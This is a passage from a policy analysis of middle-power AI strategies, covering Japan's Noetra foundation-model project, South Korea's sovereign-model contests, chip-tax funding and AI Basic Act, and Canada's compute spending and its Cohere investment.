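FRONTia is a five-year project to train foundation models (large general models that other developers can adapt) for robots and factories. Asia Times reported that on 30 June 2026 NEDO selected a joint proposal from Noetra and AIST, the national industrial research institute. Noetra, a consortium company founded by SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda, will build the models, while AIST will lead longer-term research.

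Noetra's 44 investors include the robot makers FANUC and Yaskawa, several steelmakers, Japan's three largest banks and two AI developers, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run it and calls it a last chance for Japan to matter in the coming wave of AI (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) budgeted ¥387.3 billion ($2.4 billion) for the project's first year and up to ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* reports that the government has committed funding for only the first two years. METI's evaluation plan, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), adds quarterly check-ins and twice-yearly reviews at which outside experts assess whether the project deserves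 more money. Funding the project in stages is sensible for such a fast-changing technology, although it makes long-term hiring and chip orders harder.

NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the project's basic plan from March 2026, gives two reasons why the state is paying. A competitive model needs more chips than a single Japanese company could be expected to buy, and demand for a Japanese general-purpose model depends heavily on outside events, such as foreign governments applying their trade controls abroad. The project therefore works partly as insurance. Few companies may want a Japanese model while better American ones are on sale, but many would need one if the supply stopped. Anthropic's suspension of two models three months after the plan showed that the risk was real. In Asia Times, Tamba gives the example of a factory whose production line stops because a foreign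 government has restricted the AI that controls it.

Noetra and NEDO have set out this timetable:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| From fiscal 2026 (to March 2027) | A reasoning model with good Japanese that can follow instructions |
| April 2027 | Construction of Noetra's own computing cluster begins |
| June 2028 | The cluster starts operating |
| By March 2029 | A model that handles text, images, video and audio together |
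| By March 2031 | A model that also understands space and physical properties, for use in machines |

METI's first goal for Noetra is modest. It wants the company to match the basic performance of the open-weight models that Japanese companies already use, and only then to add the abilities that robots need. It has left the exact performance targets to review committees. By fiscal 2030, METI wants 80 per cent of Japanese companies working on AI-controlled machines to use Noetra's models or data that the models generate. But it counts only companies that receive a certain amount of state support, so it could meet this target without showing that anyone would choose Noetra in an open market.

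Noetra will release its trained parameters every year, but NEDO's summary promises them only to users within Japan. NVIDIA (2026) calls the models "open" but also promises the parameters only to domestic developers and companies. Models released on these terms would strengthen Japanese industry but would not give other middle powers an alternative to American and Chinese models.

### What the cluster can do

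Noetra plans to install about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with 140 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The cluster is due to open three months after the guaranteed funding ends, and until it is running Noetra will use machines that other providers operate in Japan. No price has been published, but Tom's Hardware gives outside estimates of $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion for the hardware, roughly a third to nearly half of the maximum the state might spend on the whole project.

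This programme is small by frontier standards. At the average rate in Brookings's comparison, one of the five largest American spenders would spend Noetra's five-year maximum in about 16 days. The cluster would also have less than a third of the capacity that Britain wants from each AI Growth Zone.

Even so, Noetra could cross the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Schwab and colleagues set for a frontier developer. If each Rubin chip sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, well below its rated speed, the full cluster would reach that total in about six weeks. Japan, like France with Mistral, could then stop being a middle power under their definition while remaining well behind the leaders.

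Japan may be as short of AI engineers and researchers as it is of chips. GENIAC (2026), METI's programme for generative AI, reports that Noetra planned a team of about 100 engineers and researchers for its first year and would have to train many of them before assigning them to particular models.

### Sharing data without moving it

Noetra's investors compete with one another, and their best data contains trade secrets. One possible solution is federated learning. *Secure Data Utilization Platform Technologies Supporting Customer Co-Creation in AI Services* (Nakai, 2026) describes how Mitsubishi Electric, one of the investors, could use it to improve AI services with data from several customers. A coordinator sends each customer a copy of the model. The customer trains it on its own machines and returns the changes to the model's parameters, but keeps the raw data. The coordinator combines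 these changes into an improved model and repeats the process.

The changes can still reveal something about the data behind them. Nakai therefore combines federated learning with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that hide data and code even from whoever operates the machine. This design is for Mitsubishi Electric's customers, and Noetra may choose another. Training a very large model this way would also be awkward, because every participating factory would need powerful computers.

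Companies could instead download Noetra's finished model and adapt it on site. This would keep their data safe, but the data wouldn't improve the shared model. Every investor would then have a reason to wait for competitors to contribute first. FANUC, whose robots would be an obvious source of data, says its investment will deepen its understanding of developments in physical AI. That sounds more like a plan to follow the field than to share its data.

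Much factory data isn't ready to share. METI reports in its 2026 white paper on manufacturing that a shortage of resources makes it hard for manufacturers to adopt digital technology. In May METI and NEDO chose nine projects to prepare manufacturing and other data for AI, according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026). Preparing this data may matter more to Noetra than having a few thousand more chips.

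### Rapidus and the cost of chips

Chips receive far more public money than models. In November 2024 the government announced a framework to provide more than ¥10 trillion for semiconductors and AI up to fiscal 2030. The riskiest part is its support for Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make logic chips in Hokkaido using 2-nanometre technology, the most advanced generation now in production. A year after the framework's announcement, METI planned to raise its total support for Rapidus to about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027, nearly three times Noetra's ceiling. Private investors have been more cautious, putting in a little over ¥160 billion in February 2026.

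Rapidus made a working prototype of a 2-nanometre transistor in July 2025 and aims to begin mass production in 2027. TSMC started making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025, so Rapidus would enter the market about two years behind a much larger rival. Takashi Yunogami, a semiconductor consultant, former Hitachi engineer and persistent critic of the company, argues that Japanese companies stopped developing advanced logic chips at around 40 nanometres and cannot skip so many generations at once. The prototype addresses only part of this objection, because to be profitable Rapidus must also make millions of chips with few defects and find customers for them.

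If Rapidus succeeds, it could eventually reduce Noetra's dependence on Nvidia chips. Preferred Networks, which designs its own AI processors, agreed in January 2025 to work with Rapidus on Japanese AI infrastructure. But Noetra will have filled its cluster with Nvidia chips before that partnership could supply a replacement.

At FRONTia's launch in July 2026, Takaichi forecast ¥80 trillion of public and private investment in physical AI, including semiconductors, by fiscal 2040, according to GENIAC (2026). Asia Times reports a figure of ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI. If both figures come from the same roadmap, semiconductors account for about 87% of the ¥80 trillion.

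### Is physical AI a good speciality?

Physical AI is AI that controls machines such as robots, vehicles and production lines. Noetra is focusing on this area rather than competing with OpenAI on general models, a narrower goal that The Next Web considers more plausible. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said at the launch event that Japan still struggled to compete with the world's most advanced models, but called physical AI "truly a battle we cannot afford to lose".

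The best argument for the bet is that a middle power like Japan has practical knowledge that a larger training budget cannot immediately buy. American developers built their models largely from material on the web, which contains little about how a machine part wears down or how firmly a gripper should hold a component. Japanese manufacturers know a great deal about such things, and METI plans new datasets on friction and touch. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, also wants to use data from elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

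How long Japan's advantage lasts depends on how robots learn. If they need data from real machines, Japan's factories will remain valuable. If general models can learn most physical skills from video and simulation, the companies with the most compute will catch up quickly. They are already trying to do so. Google DeepMind has been releasing robot models since 2025, and Nvidia will supply its own alongside Noetra's.

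China is a more direct competitor. According to the International Federation of Robotics, it installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, while Japan installed 44,500. These figures measure demand rather than production, and some of the robots in Chinese factories are Japanese. But Chinese manufacturers outsold foreign ones in their home market that year for the first time, and every new production line gives them more data and another place to test products. Japan is unlikely to have more data than China, though its records may be better for precise or unusual tasks.

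METI nevertheless wants Japanese companies to win more than 30 per cent of the world market for AI robots by 2040, worth about ¥20 trillion, and to have ten million such robots working in Japan. That would mean adding roughly 700,000 a year, about 16 times the number of industrial robots installed in 2024. The comparison is loose because METI's goal covers 18 sectors, including services, but present demand is clearly far too low to meet it.

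Noetra also depends on one American company for its chips and the design of its cluster. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that Japan is giving up control of computing to keep control of its factory data and the models it trains on that data. It rejects both the praise for an "all-Japan" achievement and the dismissal of the project as dependence on a single vendor. The exchange is reasonable for a company worried about sudden interruptions, because a model on Japanese computers would keep running if Washington stopped chip exports, whereas a model that customers reach through an American company's servers could become unavailable overnight. Noetra would still struggle to train successors or replace worn-out chips, so its independence would weaken over time.

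### SoftBank's two bets

SoftBank Corp., the mobile operator behind Noetra, belongs to SoftBank Group, which is investing far more in American AI. By February 2026 the group had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI for a stake of around 13 per cent. That sum is more than ten times the maximum public budget for FRONTia. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, and has a joint venture that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies.

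SoftBank's investments in OpenAI and Noetra can support each other. SoftBank can bring Noetra its experience of large data centres, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion. But SoftBank also earns money when Japanese companies choose OpenAI, and it has much more at stake in OpenAI than in Noetra. Its OpenAI shares may help it make its views heard at a frontier developer, which most companies in middle powers cannot do, but they give the Japanese government no vote on what OpenAI builds.

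## Can South Korea turn its chip industry and conglomerates into AI of its own?

South Korea already has a profitable advanced chip industry, while Japan is paying Rapidus to rebuild its own. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and demand from AI data centres has brought a great deal of money to both companies and, through taxes, to the government. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, wants to spend part of this money on making South Korea the world's third AI power, after the United States and China, though it could reach third place and still be far behind them.

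### Paying for AI with chip taxes

On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won ($621 billion) for 2027. The budget creates a Future Fund that will channel excess tax revenue from the chip industry into economic growth and regional development, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026) reports that the two sides compromised by cutting the fund's spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion.

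The science ministry had asked for 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, 84 per cent more than in 2026. That was 57 per cent of all planned government spending on AI (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*), which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. The ministry's figure was still 9.4 trillion won the day after the Assembly voted (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*), so the Assembly seems to have left the ministry's plans largely intact.

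A separate Public Growth Fund is due to invest 150 trillion won of state and private money in seven fields over five years. By November 2026 it had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related companies, and it plans to provide more than 10 trillion in 2027 (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors*). The 8 trillion alone is several times the size of Britain's Sovereign AI Fund.

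However, chip taxes are an unreliable way to pay for a long programme because memory prices rise and fall sharply. In 2023, both Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix made heavy losses. A similar slump would shrink the Future Fund while the model developers' costs kept rising.

### How the state works through large companies

South Korea built its export industries by directing credit and protection to chaebol, family-controlled conglomerates such as Samsung, SK and LG. Its AI policy is similar. The government supplies chips, data and money, and large companies provide engineers and existing customers. SK owns both a memory maker and SK Telecom, which trains its own models. LG has a laboratory, LG AI Research. Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine and a cloud business, isn't a traditional chaebol but has a similar role. People also move between these companies and the government.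 Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon used to run LG AI Research, and President Lee's first secretary for AI came from Naver.

In August 2026 the science ministry chose groups led by SK Telecom, the telecoms company KT and the internet company Kakao to run "AI for All", a free AI service for the whole population. Several LG companies joined Kakao's group, while KT recruited start-ups. At least half of the models in each group's service must be Korean models that meet the government's standards for a home-grown model, at least 30 per cent must be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20 per cent may be foreign (서, 2026, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*). The ministry has set aside 250 billion won for 2027 and expects the service to handle ten million users a day.

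The quotas give Korean developers customers as well as subsidies, which the industry has been asking for. They also make the number of users a poor measure of quality, since people may choose the service because it is free.

### The Sovereign AI Foundation Model project

The government's main attempt to produce a Korean model began in June 2025 as a knockout contest. It aimed for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). That August the science ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, a video-game company's AI business. It planned to drop the weakest at each stage and give the rest more chips.

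The ministry offered the teams 10 billion won's worth of shared training data, and 2.8 billion won each to prepare their own. Each team had about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026, rising to about 1,000 in the second half. If each chip sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 1,000 of them running non-stop for six months would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is about a sixth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Schwab and colleagues use to define a frontier developer, so the contest was unlikely to produce a frontier model.

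The first elimination, in January 2026, depended on what "built from scratch" means. A model consists of an architecture, which is the design of its calculations, and weights, the billions of numbers that developers set through training. Developers everywhere borrow published architectures, and the ministry allowed this, but it expected each team to start with random weights and do all the training itself.

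On New Year's Day the head of another start-up, Sionic AI, had accused Upstage of adapting a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, because some of the weights in the two models were strikingly similar. Upstage opened its training records to outside inspection. Other engineers pointed out that weights of this kind look alike in many unrelated models, and the accuser apologised.

Naver Cloud had a weaker defence. The component that converted images into numbers for its model came from Alibaba's Qwen, including the weights. Naver argued that the component was standard and easy to replace. The ministry decided that using it broke the rule and removed Naver from the contest, along with NC AI, which had scored poorly.

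Naver had a point, because Alibaba cannot take back weights that Naver has already downloaded. The Nvidia chips that every team used created more dependence on a foreign supplier than this component did. But the contest was also meant to build Korean skills, and Naver had not shown that it could make the component itself.

The start-up Motif Technologies won an extra selection round and joined the three remaining teams. In August the ministry dropped it too, although its model had by far the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent firm's combined score from several tests:

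| Team | Second-round model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user evaluations. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability. Motif's index score was about 50 per cent higher than LG's, yet only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, compared with 5 points in the user evaluations. This system favours companies that already have many customers. That is reasonable for a programme to spread AI through the economy, but odd for one that aimed for 95 per cent of frontier performance.

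Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*), but the ministry did not reinstate it. Bae's past at LG is a good reason to publish the scores in full, though it doesn't show that the ministry favoured his old laboratory.

### How good are the models?

The science ministry reported that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China. Among the three teams still in the contest, Upstage's model has 79 per cent of Motif 3's score, SK Telecom's 74 per cent and LG's 66 per cent. All three would miss the contest's 95 per cent target even if Motif 3 were the leading model. Index points are not an exact measure of ability, but these gaps are large.

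Korean models also trail the best open-weight ones, which come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Bae told the Assembly in October that the third stage should bring the Korean models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide.

The government's best evidence for third place is the count of notable models, which includes eight Korean ones for 2025. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it beats the best previous result on a recognised test or is widely used or cited. The count shows that several Korean companies have the staff and equipment to train serious models, which few countries can match. But all four second-round models qualified as notable, even though their scores varied widely.

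The contest also affects the count, because a government that pays four teams to train similar models may get four entries on the list. If it gave all the chips to one team, it might get a better model but only one entry, and its ranking could fall.

### A second contest, for a frontier model

The government has now moved towards concentrating its resources. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model whose abilities alarmed cybersecurity officials, and Korean ministers concluded that the gap was too wide for the existing project to close. In October they announced a separate frontier AI project, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment from the Future Fund. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data.

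That is nearly $290,000 per chip, three to four times what outside estimates imply for Noetra's Rubin chips in Japan. Either the Korean sum covers much more than hardware, such as buildings and several years of electricity, or the two governments count chips differently. Under the same assumption as before, 10,000 chips would take just under four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Private investors must also contribute. An opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from companies, and worried that the government would press companies to pay (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The total, about $12 billion, would be nearly twice the public ceiling for Noetra, but one of the five largest American spenders would use it up in about a month.

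Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, called competing with American companies on equal terms unrealistic, but said South Korea could aim for a model nearly as good as China's best open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). South Korea is therefore trying to become a fast follower, a developer that aims to stay a fixed distance behind the frontier.

The state will take shares in the project this time instead of giving grants. Bae told the Assembly that he had first considered giving the work to the two winners of the existing contest. He changed the plan because giving each company 10,000 chips or more, instead of about 1,000, might look like favouritism. The new competition is therefore open to other companies. The ministry planned to invite bids once the budget passed and choose the recipients around February 2027 (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

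The original contest continues, with two finalists also due in February. They can apply to join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both projects can last, because companies and public bodies would probably choose a Korean frontier model over the contest winners (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae answers that many industrial users need a cheap, fast and secure model more than the most capable one. He is right about many factories, but free Chinese open-weight models already meet much of that demand. The better case for a Korean alternative is security of supply, as it is in Japan.

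### The Nvidia and OpenAI deals

The largest sources of compute are private. On 31 October 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that South Korea would deploy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. The government, Samsung, SK and the carmaker Hyundai would each get up to 50,000, and Naver would get 60,000. The companies wanted them mainly for their own businesses, including chipmaking, robots and self-driving cars.

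The total number of chips is a poor measure of South Korea's ability to train frontier models, because a chip that Samsung uses to simulate a production line doesn't help train Upstage's next model. Delivery will also take years. The 10,000 chips in the 2027 frontier plan would be a fifth of the government's share.

OpenAI's agreements were less firm. On 1 October 2025 Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate project, with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month (a wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into many chips). The letters do not oblige OpenAI to buy any wafers. OpenAI also agreed to explore building data centres with SK in the south-west of the country and with Samsung in Pohang.

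The clearest return so far is the tax revenue behind the Future Fund, and that revenue comes from memory sales to the whole AI industry. South Korea sells memory to the companies that supply frontier AI developers, then spends part of the proceeds on Nvidia chips that contain this kind of memory. The trade is profitable, but neither deal gave the South Korean government a say in what OpenAI trains.

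### The AI Basic Act

South Korea also has a law that covers frontier models directly, the AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry, as Japan's law does, but it also places duties on companies and sets fines.

Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and label its output. Those that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and energy, must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible.

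The strictest safety duties apply to models that are trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The implementing decree added the last two conditions. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in the world met all three conditions, although outside estimates already put some American models above the compute threshold. If the frontier project succeeds, the state could become part-owner of one of the first models subject to these duties.

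The Act covers conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users. A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, sells at least 10 billion won of AI services in a year, or averages a million Korean users a day. This gives officials someone to contact at the large American developers, which most middle powers lack.

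The penalties are very light. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), which is 0.003 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the 1 trillion won threshold. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but a company that ignores the order faces only the same fine.

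## Why did Canada's research lead not become an AI industry, and what is it trying now?

Canada's claim to a place in AI rests on its scientific research, as it has neither South Korea's memory-chip factories nor Japan's robot makers. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most computer scientists considered neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind almost all of today's AI, a dead end. A few Canadian funding bodies kept paying for research on them anyway.

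The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that receives public money, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton from the United States to the University of Toronto in 1987. Hinton disliked how much American AI research depended on military funding. In 2004 CIFAR put him in charge of a programme for a small international group of researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. The province of Alberta helped attract Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), to Edmonton in 2003. The grants were modest, but the funders were willing to wait for results.

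Their patience produced results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* credits Bengio and his colleagues with advances in next-word prediction and in attention, a technique that lets a model give more weight to the most relevant earlier words. It also highlights AlexNet, the 2012 program that Hinton and two students used to show how well neural networks could recognise images. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, so a university laboratory could still do leading research with equipment that a student could afford.

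### The 2017 strategy

Canada was the first country to adopt a national AI strategy. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the 2017 budget provided C$125 million (about US$90 million) for a first phase lasting until 2022, with CIFAR in charge. The money supported research chairs, which fund leading scientists at Canadian universities, and three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The institutes bring together professors and students from nearby universities and help companies use their research.

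Canada's plan to keep its AI scientists in the country worked well. CIFAR has funded more than 150 researchers through research chairs, and Mila, which Bengio founded, has a community of over 1,500 people. But several chair holders also ran local laboratories for Google, Facebook or Nvidia, so their discoveries could still help a foreign employer.

Building companies became a main aim only in the second phase, which began in 2021 with C$443.8 million. CIFAR received C$208 million of this over ten years, and the three institutes shared up to C$60 million for commercial work. C$40 million over five years, or 9 per cent of the total, went to dedicated computing for AI researchers.

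### What went wrong?

American companies were hiring Canada's best-known researchers before the strategy existed. Google bought Hinton's three-person start-up in 2013, and one of the three, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI. Microsoft bought the Montreal language-software company Maluuba in 2017. In 2020, the American company ServiceNow bought Element AI, once Canada's most prominent AI start-up.

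These cases are well known, but the national figures are much weaker evidence. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters abroad. The strategy gives no method for this count, which may include companies that Canadians founded in California and that were never based in Canada.

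Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry, has long argued that Canada pays for research and lets foreigners own the resulting patents. The government makes a similar complaint in its strategy but gives no figure for patents owned abroad or researchers who have left. Patents also explain little about who profited from the most important ideas, because Hinton's and Bengio's groups published theirs and Canadian companies could use them as freely as Google could. American companies gained more because they hired the researchers and had the chips, data and customers to use the ideas.

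Cost is the best-supported explanation for why Canada has no frontier developer. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2026 will cost US$1.1 billion, more than ten times the cost of the first phase of the Pan-Canadian strategy. AlexNet was trained on two gaming graphics cards, but funding research chairs was not enough to keep a country at the frontier once progress depended on spending at that scale.

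Private investors did not fill the gap. Canada ranked fifth in the world for AI venture capital in 2025, with C$3.1 billion, but that is only about 1 per cent of Stanford's figure for private AI investment in the United States, which has about eight times as many people. The two figures cover slightly different kinds of investment, and a few enormous American funding rounds widen the difference, but it is very large even allowing for both. A small number of Canadian companies received much of the C$3.1 billion. The government's claim that growing companies face a particular shortage of funding is plausible, although the government doesn't say how large the shortage is.

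Canadian companies have also been slow to adopt AI. Statistics Canada found that 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government puts the share among small and medium-sized companies at about 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in France and 26 per cent in Germany. Low adoption must make it harder for start-ups to find their first buyers at home, but it cannot be the main reason Canada has no frontier developer, because Germany has none either.

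Ministers blame low adoption on poor AI skills and a lack of trust, and one international survey ranks Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy. But 78 per cent of the businesses that don't use AI told Statistics Canada that they could not see how it would help with what they sell. Free training may not persuade them, and some may be right that AI would not help.

Computing power is scarce too. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centres, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate cited in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026). Britain reports roughly 2,000 megawatts, though it may use a broader definition. Canadian start-ups mostly rent foreign cloud services, and Ali Asaria, who heads one of them, Transformer Lab, said almost nobody had capacity for sale at any price.

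### The Act that failed

Justin Trudeau's government tried to regulate AI before it tried to build much computing capacity. In 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. The bill left the definition of high impact to later regulations, so companies and the public could not tell whom it would cover. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and in late 2023 ministers proposed amendments to extend the bill to general-purpose models.

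Critics attacked the bill's vague wording and the lack of public consultation. The bill died in January 2025, when Trudeau suspended parliament. David Lametti, a former justice minister who is now Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the bill had been "edging more towards the European model".

Mark Carney, who became prime minister that March, made the former broadcaster Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister. Solomon has dropped the idea of one law for all AI in favour of narrower measures on privacy, deepfakes and online safety. *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* (Stan, 2026) noted that the government's plans had no firm timetable for safety rules. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, complains that Canada presents itself as the anchor of a middle-power alternative to the AI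 race but has no working AI law. Canada currently has no law aimed at how frontier developers train their models.

### What the compute money has bought

Trudeau's government was more successful at finding money for computers. Its April 2024 budget promised C$2 billion over five years. The government's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides this into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time.

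Most of this has not yet produced new machines. The largest project is a public supercomputer for researchers and companies, with about C$890 million to build and run it over seven years. Only Canadian universities and non-profits can lead it, according to the Government of Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. Applications closed on 1 June 2026. Solomon had not chosen a builder by the end of October, and he promised a decision "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Britain took about two years to get its Isambard-AI supercomputer running.

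In the meantime, Canadian researchers and businesses can apply to use European machines, including Germany's JUPITER, because Canada joined the European supercomputing network on 30 October.

The subsidy for computing time has moved faster. In May 2026 Solomon awarded C$66 million to 44 companies, an average of C$1.5 million each (BetaKit, *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund*). He had just announced work with the telecoms company Telus on three large data centres in British Columbia, but said these would not supply the 44 projects. The money could therefore help companies immediately without adding much to Canada's own capacity.

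### AI for All

Solomon had promised a new national strategy by the end of 2025. Carney launched it on 4 June 2026 under the name AI for All. He wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, five times the present share, and up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031. The main new sums are:

- C$700 million more for companies' computing time
- C$500 million for a Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can buy shares in AI companies
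- C$500 million for regional programmes to spread and commercialise AI
- C$200 million for a "mission" to improve health care
- C$200 million for two health-data projects
- C$130 million to help the national institutes turn research into companies

These add up to about C$2.2 billion, close to the C$2.3 billion total that Stan reports.

The strategy also covers much larger private projects. The government expects Canadian businesses to need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and is negotiating partnerships that would provide 850 megawatts, about 15 per cent of that. It expects hyperscalers to supply much of the rest.

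Even Canadian-owned data centres may not help Canadian start-ups. Builders need customers with good credit and long contracts before they can borrow, and they currently have many to choose from, so few would pick a young company over a large foreign one. In the November 2026 budget the government therefore promised to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 megawatts. Nichols explains that ministers seem likely to group start-ups together and guarantee the start-ups' agreed purchases. Taxpayers would carry the risk that some start-ups fail. Sean Mullin, who helped design the 2024 compute strategy, thinks 500 megawatts is a lot now but may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

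### Carney's announcement at Mila

At Mila on 29 October 2026, Carney announced the largest single commitment so far, an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the Toronto developer Cohere. The maximum is well over 1.5 times the total that Britain's Sovereign AI fund had to invest when it started.

The prime minister's office (2026) outlined the terms in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*. The government will buy shares in stages, alongside private investors that include Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. In return, Cohere has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional computing there, and keep its headquarters and legal home in the country.

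If the government invests the full amount, Cohere's computing promise will require it to spend only C$100 million more than it received from the state. The promise about headquarters deals more directly with Canada's history of losing companies, and Solomon told BetaKit that the government was buying stakes to stop such departures (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). But the published commitments don't include a government veto over a sale, and a foreign owner could keep an office in Toronto while making the important decisions elsewhere. Ottawa's main protection is its existing power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.

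The Conservative opposition wants the full terms of the government's $1.6 billion investment in Cohere and questions why the state needed to invest at all (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*). The question is fair, since Cohere could attract money from Nvidia. The government's best answer is that private investors would not have insisted on Canadian jobs and a Canadian headquarters.

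Ministers call Cohere one of a handful of frontier model companies in the world, although it falls below Schwab and colleagues' threshold. It sells mainly to businesses and governments that want to keep control of sensitive data. The same strategy also praises LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero aims to build AI that could supervise frontier developers' autonomous agents. It may give Canada more influence over frontier AI than Cohere does if it succeeds and those developers choose to use its work.

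### From commercialization to control

Lametti said in November 2026 that Canada had wanted to earn more from its discoveries, but that in a "post-Davos world", a reference to Carney's January speech, it also wanted to stop relying on "hyperscalers that are south of the border". He said the real digital divide was the gap in computing power between a few companies and every government, including the American one.

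Canada's dependence on the United States, its main AI supplier, had come to look more dangerous. American tariffs of 50 per cent on billions of dollars' worth of Canadian goods took effect in August after trade talks failed, and Carney promised to retaliate "dollar for dollar" (Research Money, *The Short Report*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations also points to Anthropic's suspension of two models in June under a US export directive. With a trade war under way, Canada has good reason to ask what else the US government might restrict.

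Lametti's explanation omits that Trudeau's government announced the C$2 billion for computing seven months before Donald Trump won his second election. At the time, the usual argument for the spending was that Canadian researchers and start-ups needed more chips. The quarrel with Washington later gave the programme a second purpose and made a state shareholding in Cohere easier to defend.

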